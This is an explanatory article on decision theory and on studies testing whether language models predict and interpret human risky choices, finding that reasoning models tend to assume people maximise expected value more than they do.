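# How Well Language Models Represent Human Irrationality, and Why It Matters for AI That Communicates with People

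## How people depart from rational choice, and how a language model can represent it

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training, they answer questions, give advice, carry out tasks and stand in for people in surveys. Much of this work depends on some account of how people make decisions. For example, an assistant that explains a drug's side effects has to allow for how patients react to a one-in-a-thousand risk. A program that learns a shopper's tastes from past purchases needs a rule linking tastes to purchases.

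People's decisions often depart from the textbook standard of rationality, and many of these departures are predictable. A cognitive bias is a regular, predictable departure from a stated standard of rational judgement or choice, and psychologists have reported dozens of them. Researchers have recently begun to ask how well language models capture such biases, and some have found that the models overestimate how rational people are. Because a language model contains no written theory of decision-making, researchers study its implicit model of choice, meaning the assumptions about human decisions that its predictions and inferences reveal.

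### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 5% chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 = $5. Someone choosing between that gamble and a sure $7 should take the $7 if they want the highest expected value.

Expected value treats every dollar alike, although an extra $100 usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Expected utility theory therefore replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), a number for how good the outcome is for the person, and weights the utilities by their probabilities:

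EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

An even chance of 1,000 or nothing has an expected value of 500, which is more than a sure 450. But for a person whose utility is the square root of the amount, the sure 450 has a utility of 21.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 15.8, so this person does better to take the 450. Economists define risk aversion as preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its foundation in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that anyone whose preferences meet three conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The person must rank all options consistently, must treat no option as infinitely better than another, and must not reverse a preference between two options when each is mixed with the same third option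 in the same proportion.

Experiments on language models often use the simpler standard. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) both count the option with the highest expected value as the rational one. This makes scoring easy, but it counts the cautious person who takes the 450 as irrational, even though she breaks no rule of expected utility theory.

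### Prospect theory

Some common choices also break the rules of expected utility theory. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked students and university staff to make hypothetical choices involving Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family had about 3,000 a month. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. No utility function fits both majorities, because taking the sure 3,000 implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), and taking the 20% chance of 4,000 implies the opposite. People evidently value certainty itself. When the researchers turned the gains into losses, the preference reversed, and 92% preferred an 80% risk of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

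Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory, a model of risky choice that makes two changes to expected utility. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, instead of as total wealth. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which differs from its probability. This weight is separate from the person's estimate of the odds. A person may know that a chance is 5% and still let it count for more than 5% in the decision.

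Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the model and estimated its parameters. They recruited 25 graduate students, who compared a long series of gambles with sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. For the median participant, the value function was:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar counts slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion by making a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. In separate questions about bets with even chances of winning and losing, the median participant required a possible gain of $202 to accept a possible loss of $100.

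The decision weight for a probability p came from a second function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A γ of 1 would leave every probability unchanged. Values below 1 raise small probabilities and lower moderate and large ones, so an increase from 0% to 5% or from 95% to 100% has far more effect than one from 50% to 55%.

These formulas reverse the verdict on the choice between $7 and a 5% chance of $100:

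- **Weight of the chance:** with γ at 0.61, w(0.05) is about 0.13, so the 5% counts as about 13%.
- **Value of the prize:** 100^0.88 is about 57.5.
- **Value of the gamble:** 0.13 × 57.5 is about 7.6, using the unrounded weight.
- **Value of the sure $7:** 7^0.88 is about 5.5.

The gamble wins, and a sure payment would have to reach about $10 to match it. A person with these parameters turns down $7 for a gamble with an expected value of $5. Tversky and Kahneman's participants liked the gamble even more, since their median cash value for it was $14. The single set of parameters is a compromise across many gambles, and it fits this one rather poorly. It does much better on three related gambles:

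| Gamble | Expected value | Median sure amount judged equal | Amount from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The four rows illustrate what psychologists call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and they avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 participants, 22 showed the whole pattern. The pattern also explains why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In the 1979 study, 72% of respondents preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, while 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. The two options in each pair had the same expected value.

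An adviser who describes the same outcomes differently can move the reference point from which a listener counts gains and losses, and so can change the listener's choice. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and neither expected value nor expected utility theory allows for it.

### Limited time, information and effort

Prospect theory describes a pattern of choices without explaining where the pattern comes from. One family of explanations begins with the effort of deciding. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has near-complete information, stable preferences and unlimited skill in computation. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that they look for an outcome that is good enough. A person selling a house, for example,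 may settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next, and so can't compare them all and pick the best. Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Sixteen further moves allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a search for clearly winning positions cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100.

Simon's term for decision-making limited by time, information and mental effort is bounded rationality. The term is broad, because countless ways of thinking respect some limit or other. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give a sharper version, which they call resource rationality. They ask which heuristic, or mental shortcut, makes the best use of a limited mind. The best one maximises

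expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort spent

A person choosing among seven gambles, who wants to win at least $5, may take the second one after seeing that all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75. Gamble five might be better, but looking further takes time and attention. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution and learning have already mostly solved the problem of balancing better choices against the effort of finding them, leaving people with simple rules to follow instead of an optimisation to do in their heads. They also present the idea as a method for building models of the mind, and leave open how closely people approach the optimum.

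If resource rationality is right about a bias, the bias may be a sensible way to save effort even though it violates expected utility theory. Lieder and Griffiths note that later analyses have disputed whether many reported biases are errors. One example is the preference cycle, in which someone seems inconsistent because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Much of the evidence for such cycles compares choices made at different times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may have changed their minds.

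Researchers also disagree about how large some biases are. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. This is somewhat below the 1992 estimate of 2.25, but it still means that losses weigh nearly twice as much as gains. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments with small stakes, or with repeated gains and losses, in which participants showed no loss aversion. A language model that predicts little loss aversion over a $2 bet may therefore be correct. Because a textbook bias may be weak or absent in a given task, the safest test compares the model's predictions with what people did in that task.

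### Choice with noise

People are also inconsistent with themselves. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in different sessions, the correlation between a participant's earlier and later valuations averaged only 0.55. A model that names one option with certainty cannot describe such behaviour, so researchers usually add randomness. The most common way to do this is the logit choice rule, also called Boltzmann or noisy rationality:

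P(j) = exp(β × U_j) / [exp(β × U₁) + exp(β × U₂) + … + exp(β × Uₙ)]

P(j) is the probability of choosing option j, U_j is the option's utility, and n is the number of options. The parameter β measures how decisive the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to choose the best option. Liu and colleagues fix β at 1, while Ge and colleagues estimate decisiveness from the choices.

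The rule adds noise to whatever utilities a researcher gives it, and noise alone cannot produce a bias. In the choice between $7 and the gamble, suppose β is 1 and utility equals expected value. The gamble then has a utility of 5 and the $7 has a utility of 7, so the rule gives the person a 12% chance of choosing the gamble. With the prospect-theory values of 7.6 for the gamble and 5.5 for the $7, that chance rises to 88%. No positive β could raise it above 50% using expected values, because the rule always makes the option with higher utility more likely. A forecaster who treats people as rational but noisy will therefore get the majority's choice wrong whenever most people choose the option with the lower expected value.

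### Three questions for a language model

A researcher can put this choice to a language model in three ways. She can ask the model to choose for itself, or to predict what a person will choose, which is called choice prediction. She can also tell the model that somebody took the gamble and ask what this suggests about the person's preferences, which is called preference inference.

Going by expected value, a model choosing for itself should take the $7, but a model predicting the typical participant in Tversky and Kahneman's study should name the gamble. One system can give both answers, as a good financial adviser would, but it may not. A model may calculate expected values correctly and wrongly expect people to act on them. Another may take the gamble itself, as people tend to, yet be unable to say what people would do when asked directly. A test of a model's own choices therefore cannot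 replace a test of its predictions.

The wording of an experiment can make this distinction unclear. In one of their tasks, Liu and colleagues asked models what "you" would choose and treated the answers as coming from simulated participants, which are language models that answer in place of people in a study or survey. The same answers could equally be evidence of the models' own attitudes to risk. The correct reading depends on what role the instructions gave the model.

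Preference inference runs in the opposite direction from prediction. It usually starts from a rule such as the logit rule and turns it around with Bayes' theorem:

P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A set of preferences is more credible the more plausible it was beforehand and the more likely it makes the observed choice. Suppose one person in ten is a thrill-seeker who takes the gamble 95% of the time. After seeing someone take the gamble, an observer who expects everyone else to follow expected value, and so to take it 12% of the time, should put the chance that this person is a thrill-seeker at 47%. An observer who uses the prospect-theory figure of 88% for everyone else should put it at about 11%, barely above the initial 10%. Both observers reason correctly from the same act, and their estimates differ because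 they make different assumptions about how most people choose.

Predicting a choice correctly doesn't show why the person made it, because different motives can lead to the same choice. One person takes the gamble because she gives a 5% chance of winning too much weight, and another takes it because she enjoys gambling. The same prediction is correct for both, but an adviser would want to treat them differently. The first might welcome a reminder that the gamble pays $5 on average, while the second may know this and not care.

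Inferred preferences are also hard to score, because researchers can check a predicted choice against a real one but cannot observe a person's preferences directly. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the models' inferences with those of human observers and with formal models of rational inference. Earlier psychological research had found that people tend to interpret others' choices as rational. Close agreement with human observers is good evidence that a model interprets behaviour as people do, but much weaker evidence that the interpretation is true.

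### Kinds of language model

The answers to all three questions may depend on how developers trained the model. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues list several common forms of post-training: training to follow instructions, training on people's preferences between answers, and training in mathematical reasoning. They use "conversational models" for models built mainly for dialogue and "reasoning models" for those trained to work through problems. Developers often combine these forms of training, so comparing two finished products seldom shows which stage caused a difference between them. Comparing the same model before and after a particular stage is more informative.

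How a researcher prompts a model also matters. Liu and colleagues tested their models both with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering, and with zero-shot prompting, their term for asking for an immediate answer. Reasoning models use chain-of-thought by default, and other models can be prompted to use it. The distinction is important for questions about gambles because a model that writes out its steps can multiply payoffs by probabilities, and the result may influence its prediction about people who never do that calculation.

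### Measuring the fit

To compare a model with people, researchers often work with shares. They put the same problem to the model many times, or ask it for a percentage, and set the result beside the share of participants who chose each option. Three measures are common:

- **Correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely the model's shares rise and fall with people's shares from one problem to the next.
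- **Mean squared error** is the average of the squared differences between the two sets of shares, so that 0 is a perfect match and large misses count heavily.
- **Log-likelihood** is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices people actually made, and values closer to zero are better.

Correlation and mean squared error can disagree. Suppose that in three problems 40%, 50% and 60% of people choose the gamble, and a model predicts 10%, 50% and 90%. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise linearly with the actual rates, but the mean squared error is 0.06, nine times the error from predicting 50% every time. A model that predicts more lopsided choices than people actually make may therefore still score well on correlation. Ge and colleagues rely mainly on correlation because they want to know whether two patterns of choice move together, and they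 report that the two measures usually lead to the same conclusion in their data.

Log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. If a person takes the gamble over the $7, a model that gave this choice a probability of 88% scores −0.13, and a model that gave it 12% scores −2.12. A model that gave it a probability of zero would have a total score of minus infinity, however well it did on every other problem.

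## Predicting which gamble people will choose

Liu and colleagues (posted in 2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) tested how well five language models predict people's choices on thousands of problems, such as choosing between $7 and a 5% chance of $100. When the models reasoned step by step, they usually predicted that people would take the option with the higher expected value, and the strongest models almost always did. People took that option much less often. All five models came out in the first half of 2024, so they are now several generations old. The required answer format also caused part of the measured error.

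### The data and the tasks

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k, the dataset that the human choices came from. At the time it was the largest public collection of people's choices between gambles. The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the 13,006 problems is a choice between two gambling machines. In one problem, reproduced in *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise, while machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. Machine A has the higher expected value, at $24.65 against $21.10, but machine B always pays at least $21.

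At least 15 people faced each problem, and each of them answered it five times. The dataset records the share of answers that went to each machine. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that showed the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

They tested Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and set them three tasks:

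- In the one-person task, the model predicted which machine a person would choose.
- In the proportion task, it estimated the percentage of people who would choose each machine.
- In the own-choice task, it chose a machine itself, as a simulated participant.

The models did each task twice, once answering immediately and once after chain-of-thought reasoning. Claude 3 Opus did only the one-person task because of the cost, and its published results cover only the answers it gave after reasoning.

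For immediate answers in the one-person and own-choice tasks, Liu and colleagues asked the two Llama models and GPT-4-Turbo each question as many times as the problem had participants, between 15 and 33, and averaged the results. They took only one immediate answer per problem from GPT-4o. For reasoned answers they asked each question only once, because in a trial on 1,000 problems the models gave the same reasoned answer every time.

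### What the models predicted

The results for the one-person task are below. "Error" is the mean squared error against the share of people who chose each machine, and "EV" is the choice with the higher expected value.

| Model | Answer | Correlation with people | Error | Correlation with EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Immediate | 0.38 | 0.128 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reasoned | 0.46 | 0.197 | 0.57 |
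| Llama-3-70B | Immediate | 0.53 | 0.114 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B | Reasoned | 0.62 | 0.163 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Reasoned | 0.58 | 0.171 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Immediate | 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Reasoned | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Immediate | 0.48 | 0.199 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoned | 0.61 | 0.164 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the higher-value option, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions. This gap is the main evidence that the models assume people are more rational than they are. The errors that Liu and colleagues report beside these correlations imply that the figure for people counts only which machine the majority chose in each problem. If so, the majority chose the higher-value machine in about 74% of problems, and GPT-4o predicted that they would choose it in about 97%. In at least 23% of problems, therefore, GPT-4o predicted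 the higher-value machine but most people chose the other one.

The 0.61 in the table compares predictions with the exact share of people who chose each machine, while the 0.48 uses only majorities, so the two numbers don't show that GPT-4o predicts people better than expected value does. GPT-4o's reasoned predictions are so close to the expected-value rule that the rule itself would probably score about the same.

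Results were almost identical when the models chose for themselves. GPT-4o's reasoned choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the higher-value gamble and 0.61 with people's choices, and GPT-4-Turbo's had correlations of 0.91 and 0.62. A model that distinguished good choices from typical ones should have given different answers in the two tasks. These models seem to have identified the better gamble and given it as their prediction of what people would choose.

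None of the immediate answers, however, followed expected value more closely than people did, and they predicted people's choices only moderately well. Only the reasoned answers therefore support the claim that the models overestimate human rationality.

### Ignoring the probabilities

To find out what produced the immediate answers, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of choice from psychology and economics to GPT-4-Turbo's predictions in the one-person task. Each choice model is a hypothesis about the decision process implied by those predictions, and a lower error means a better fit.

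Simple rules of thumb, such as picking the machine with the best possible payoff, did poorly, with errors between 0.18 and 0.21. Expected value had an error of 0.161, and expected utility had a lower error of 0.114, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correctly account for people valuing money non-linearly. Prospect theory did hardly any better because its fitted weighting function was almost straight. The immediate predictions therefore showed little sign of the extra weight that people give to small chances.

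Mixture of Theories, a model Joshua Peterson and colleagues proposed in 2021, fit best, with an error of 0.098. It combines two utility functions with two functions for weighting probabilities. When researchers fit it to people's choices, one weighting function is usually a straight line and the other is S-shaped. For GPT-4-Turbo, one was a straight line and the other was nearly flat.

A flat function gives every outcome the same weight, however likely it is. A forecaster using one would treat a 5% chance of $100 as an even chance, value it at $50, and expect nearly everybody to turn down the sure $7. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo ignored probabilities in a minority of cases and expected roughly rational behaviour in the rest. The minority must be fairly small, because a rule that always treats outcomes as equally likely fitted badly on its own, with an error of 0.202. The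 evidence is indirect. Mixture of Theories is more flexible than its rivals, which makes it easier to fit to any set of answers, and its error is still large.

### The instructions and the payment rule

The prompts may have pushed the models towards using expected value. Each one stated that the choice was made "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Taken literally, that goal calls for multiplying payoffs by probabilities, whatever a model would otherwise predict about people. Liu and colleagues did not test a version without the sentence, so the size of its effect is unknown.

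The payment rule raises a separate problem. According to the prompts, participants would receive 10% of their reward as a bonus, or no bonus if the reward was negative, so losses on the screen cost them nothing. Suppose one machine pays $10 for sure and the other has an even chance of paying $40 or losing $30. The stated payoffs have expected values of $10 and $5, but the expected bonuses are $1 and $2. A participant who wanted the most money should therefore gamble, but she would count as irrational if judged by the stated payoffs.

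It isn't clear how many problems this affects. Where it does, some of the apparent irrationality may be a sensible response to the real incentives. The models had the same information, but when they reasoned, the stronger ones still followed the stated payoffs almost every time. This could still be a failure to predict people, but a different failure from the one the study's title describes.

The participants also had information that the models lacked. They answered each problem five times and received feedback, whereas the prompts described a single choice and did not mention feedback.

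### Excess rationality or missing variability

Reasoning raised the correlation between predictions and people's choices in all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it, but it also raised the squared error in three of them. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.64, for example, while its error rose from 0.137 to 0.160.

This is probably because a single reasoned prediction is either 0 or 1, while people are usually split. If 65% of people choose machine A, a model that predicts A is right about the majority, but its squared error is (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12. Predicting an even split requires no knowledge of the problem, yet its squared error is only (0.5 − 0.65)² = 0.02. An average of 15 or more immediate answers can fall between 0 and 1, which avoids much of the extra error. GPT-4o was the only model whose error fell with reasoning, and also the only one that had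 given a single immediate answer, so its predictions were already limited to 0 or 1 without reasoning.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Let s be the standard deviation of people's shares from one problem to the next, and r the correlation between predictions and shares. If predictions are all 0 or 1, and both predictions and shares average one half, then

mean squared error = 0.25 + s² − r × s

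GPT-4-Turbo's reasoned predictions have a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.63 and an error of 0.160, which gives an s of about 0.22. The other models' figures give about the same value. Answering "50%" to every problem would produce an error of s², or about 0.05, which is less than half the lowest error in the table. Answering only 0 or 1 would produce an error of at least about 0.08, even if every answer matched the majority's choice.

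The same figures imply that less extreme predictions would be much more accurate. With an s of 0.22, the best single adjustment is to record "64% choose A" instead of 100% each time GPT-4-Turbo predicted A. This would cut the squared error from 0.16 to about 0.03. Roughly four-fifths of the error therefore comes from predictions that are too lopsided, and the rest comes from predictions that favour the wrong machine or fail to separate close calls from clear ones.

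The proportion task let the models answer with any percentage, so it tests whether the format of the one-person task was the whole problem. If it were, the errors should have fallen to about 0.03. With reasoning, the error fell to 0.120 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.128 for GPT-4o, still more than twice the error of always answering 50%. The correlations with people hardly changed, at 0.62 and 0.58, and the correlations with the higher-value option fell only to 0.85. Judging from these figures, GPT-4-Turbo's percentages varied about twice as much from problem to problem as the actual percentages of people choosing each option.

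So even when the question was explicitly about a crowd, the two models predicted much more agreement than there was, usually in favour of the higher-value machine. Under the logit choice rule, their forecasts imply a β that is too high. This makes the two explanations harder to separate, because predicting that 95% of people will take the better gamble, when 65% do, understates human variability and also overstates human rationality.

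This check rests on the reasoned answers of only two models. Llama-3-70B's percentages had a correlation of 0.84 with the higher-value option but only 0.10 with people, which is hard to reconcile with the corresponding correlations of 0.80 and 0.62 in the one-person task. The results for GPT-4o's immediate answers are unusable because the three published figures for its fit with people match those for Llama-3-70B's reasoned answers in the one-person task to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

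The variability objection also cannot explain the gap between 97% and 74% in the comparison of majorities, because whether most people chose the higher-value machine doesn't depend on how lopsided the split was. Chance accounts for some of the gap, since a sample of 15 to 33 people can produce a majority either way when preferences are nearly even. The participants may also account for some of it. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* reports that people in choices13k tended towards an even split even when one gamble was plainly better than the other, and suggests that their decisions were unusually noisy. The same predictions might be more accurate for more attentive participants.

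### Profiles, monkeys and human forecasters

Liu and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on the age and sex of the person choosing. They asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of women and men aged 18–35, 45–60 and 65–85. Age and sex made almost no difference. With reasoning, the predictions' correlation with the higher-value option stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 for all six groups, and their correlation with people's choices stayed between 0.53 and 0.55. Choices13k has no data on its participants' age or sex, so this test could show whether the predictions changed, but not whether they were right for any group.

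The researchers then asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for a monkey. The predictions it made after reasoning became less rational, and their correlation with the higher-value option fell to 0.87. They also matched people's choices better, and that correlation rose to 0.63.

This odd result helps judge the variability objection. If GPT-4o had only added random mistakes for the monkey, its correlation with people would have fallen. Because the correlation rose, GPT-4o must have tended to depart from expected value on problems where people do too. It could therefore produce some of the right deviations, but did not apply them when the prompt described a person. The effect comes from one model and one prompt, and it disappeared when GPT-4o answered without reasoning. The monkey's correlation with people was then 0.48, slightly below the range of 0.50 to 0.53 for the human profiles.

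Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to predict the choices in choices13k, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o was worse than an ordinary person at this task. They cite a 2006 study in which David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are. Someone who sees that most people would avoid a gamble tends to underestimate how strongly they would avoid it. Human forecasters may therefore make a milder version of the models' mistake.

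### Gambles described in words

People outside a laboratory seldom see exact probabilities. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) studies choices between options described without numbers. To build the 1,000 problems in their dataset, TextualChoices-1K, the researchers had a language model turn numerical gambles into short descriptions. About 31 people on the recruitment site Prolific then answered each problem once, without feedback, for a bonus that depended on the gamble behind the description.

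In one of Marantz and Plonsky's examples, the first option pays 1 for sure, and the second pays 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. Anyone who sees the numbers should take the second, since it always pays more. The description of the first option mentions its consistency and its lack of surprisingly high rewards, while the description of the second recommends it to risk-takers in search of a larger gain. A cautious person who reads only the descriptions could sensibly pick the first. Marantz and Plonsky point out that almost any choice can count as rational when the numbers are hidden. Their study tests how well a model predicts choices between options described in ordinary language, but for this reason it can't show whether the model overestimates people's rationality.

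They used 900 problems to train and select their prediction methods and kept the other 100 for testing. Accuracy here means the share of test problems where the prediction and the real result fell on the same side of 50%.

| Method | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on the worded problems and on numerical gambles | 0.0110 | 88% |
| GPT-4o trained on the worded problems only | 0.0121 | 87% |
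| Untrained language model choosing as a participant, with answers rescaled | 0.0170 | 87% |
| Untrained model given ten personalities based on psychological theory, with answers rescaled | 0.0220 | 81% |
| Features based on psychological theory, extracted by a language model | 0.0395 | 73% |

The untrained model identified the more popular option as often as the trained GPT-4o did. Training mainly improved the estimates of how large the majority would be. The untrained model's error of 0.0170 is not comparable with the errors of 0.11 to 0.20 in the one-person task, because Marantz and Plonsky first fitted a regression, a statistical formula that converted the model's answers into realistic shares. This is the same kind of correction as recording "64%" in place of "100%". The low error after it is further evidence that an untrained model's answers can contain good information about people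 even when they are badly scaled.

The error also depended on how the model gave its answers. The best regression had an error of 0.017 when the untrained model chose repeatedly between the two options, and 0.028 when it gave a preference rating from 0 to 100.

Marantz and Plonsky also used 1,039 numerical problems from choices13k, all without feedback or hidden probabilities. After training on most of these, GPT-4o had an error of 0.0104 on the remaining 104. BEAST-GB, a specialised system that combines a psychological theory of choice with machine learning, did slightly better at 0.0094. Liu and colleagues used different problems, so the two sets of results are only loosely comparable. Still, GPT-4o can learn to predict shares of human choices closely from examples, though it lacked a good default assumption about people in the earlier experiment.

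In the worded problems, some descriptions were written to make an option attractive and others to put people off. A model could therefore predict many of the choices by noticing which description sounds more inviting, without understanding how people treat risk. There are also only 100 test problems, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### Evidence from later models

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the gamble experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is SimBench, in which Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including 500 problems from choices13k. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, all released in 2025. The researchers asked the post-trained models what percentage of a group would choose each option, much as in the proportion task.

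The scoring deals directly with the problem of lopsided answers:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from people's shares ÷ average distance of a uniform guess)

For a choice between two machines, the distance is the gap between the predicted and actual percentages, and a uniform guess is 50% for each machine. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing 50%. Across all 20 datasets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

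Hu and colleagues found that the leading models did worse on choices between actions, including the gambles, than on survey questions about opinions and attitudes. Reasoning did not clearly improve the predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1, while o4-mini's rose by about one point when it reasoned for longer. Hu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that written reasoning makes the predictions too rational, because people mostly use mental shortcuts. The reasoning scores combine all the datasets, and the study does not compare predictions with expected value, so it does not show whether the 2025 models still lean towards the gamble with the higher expected value.

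The language a model works in may also affect its accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), a smaller study, compared two models' simulated lottery choices with real people's. Both models' choices differed more from the human choices in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, choosing for itself, took a gamble 99% of the time when it had a higher expected value than the sure option, and 3% of the time when it had a lower one. Ge and colleagues also found that reasoning models tend towards rational choices. In the 2024 experiment, when models reasoned before predicting what people would choose, their predictions closely resembled their own choices. If that is still true, models like GPT-5.2 will overestimate how often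 people choose the option with the higher expected value. But newer models may have learned to distinguish their own choice from the typical person's.

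## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Liu and colleagues also gave their five models the reverse task of judging how much somebody liked an item from what that person had chosen. After reasoning, GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, although it had predicted choices between gambles rather badly. Both results make sense if GPT-4o interprets people the way people interpret one another, because human observers also tend to expect too much rationality. But the task involved only unnamed candies and electric shocks, and models have done much worse when they had to learn a person's tastes over several choices.

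### Reasoning backwards from a choice

An observer can see that someone chose option c, but not the utilities u which that person attaches to the items on offer. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possible set of utilities:

P(u | c) = P(c | u) × P(u) / P(c)

P(u) is the probability of those utilities before the choice is observed. P(c | u) is the probability that a person with those utilities would make the choice. It is usually calculated with the logit choice rule, here with β = 1 and each option's utility equal to the sum of its items' utilities. P(c) is the probability of the choice averaged over all possible sets of utilities. If nearly anyone would make a choice, such as taking a bag of four candies over a single candy, P(c) is high and we learn little from the choice.

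Suppose that each item is worth either 0 or 1 to the chooser, with equal odds, and that the chooser takes item X.

- **X was the only option:** the chooser takes X whatever it is worth, so the probability that X is worth 1 stays at 0.50.
- **X over A:** if X is worth 1, the chance of choosing it is 73% when A is worth 0 and 50% when A is worth 1, for an average of 0.62. If X is worth 0, the chances are 50% and 27%, for an average of 0.38. The probability that X is worth 1 is therefore 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38) = 0.62.
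- **X over A and B together:** the averages are 0.50 if X is worth 1 and 0.29 if it is worth 0, so the probability is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.29) = 0.63.

Giving up two items for X is only slightly stronger evidence that X is valuable than giving up one, because both of those items may be worthless. If each item is instead worth either 2 or 6, the probability that X is worth 6 is 0.74 after someone chooses X over A, and 0.90 after someone chooses X over A and B.

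The answer also depends on how rational the observer thinks the chooser is. If each item is worth either 0 or 1, an observer who thinks people choose at random learns nothing from seeing someone choose X over A, and still estimates X's value at 0.50. An observer who thinks people always take the better item, and choose at random only between equals, raises the estimate to 0.75. Someone who overestimates people's rationality will therefore infer too much from a single choice.

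### How people read each other's choices

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people reason in this way. Each of 85 students ranked 47 cards, each showing a choice that someone had made from up to five options. The chosen option always included item X. For about half of the students, the items were candies, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For the others, the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate X.

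Jern and colleagues compared the average rankings with two rational models that apply Bayes' theorem to the logit choice rule. One ordered the choices by the expected utility of X, and the other by the probability that X was the chooser's favourite item. For candies, both models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93.

A cruder rule that ordered choices only by how surprising they were reached 0.74 for candies. It goes wrong when, for example, all four options contain X. Any particular pick then has a one-in-four chance, so it is fairly surprising, but it reveals nothing about whether the person likes X. The students ranked such choices low.

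The match was weaker for shocks partly because many students seem to have used simple cues. For 21 of the 39 students in that analysis, a single feature of the choice fitted their ranking better than the rational model did.

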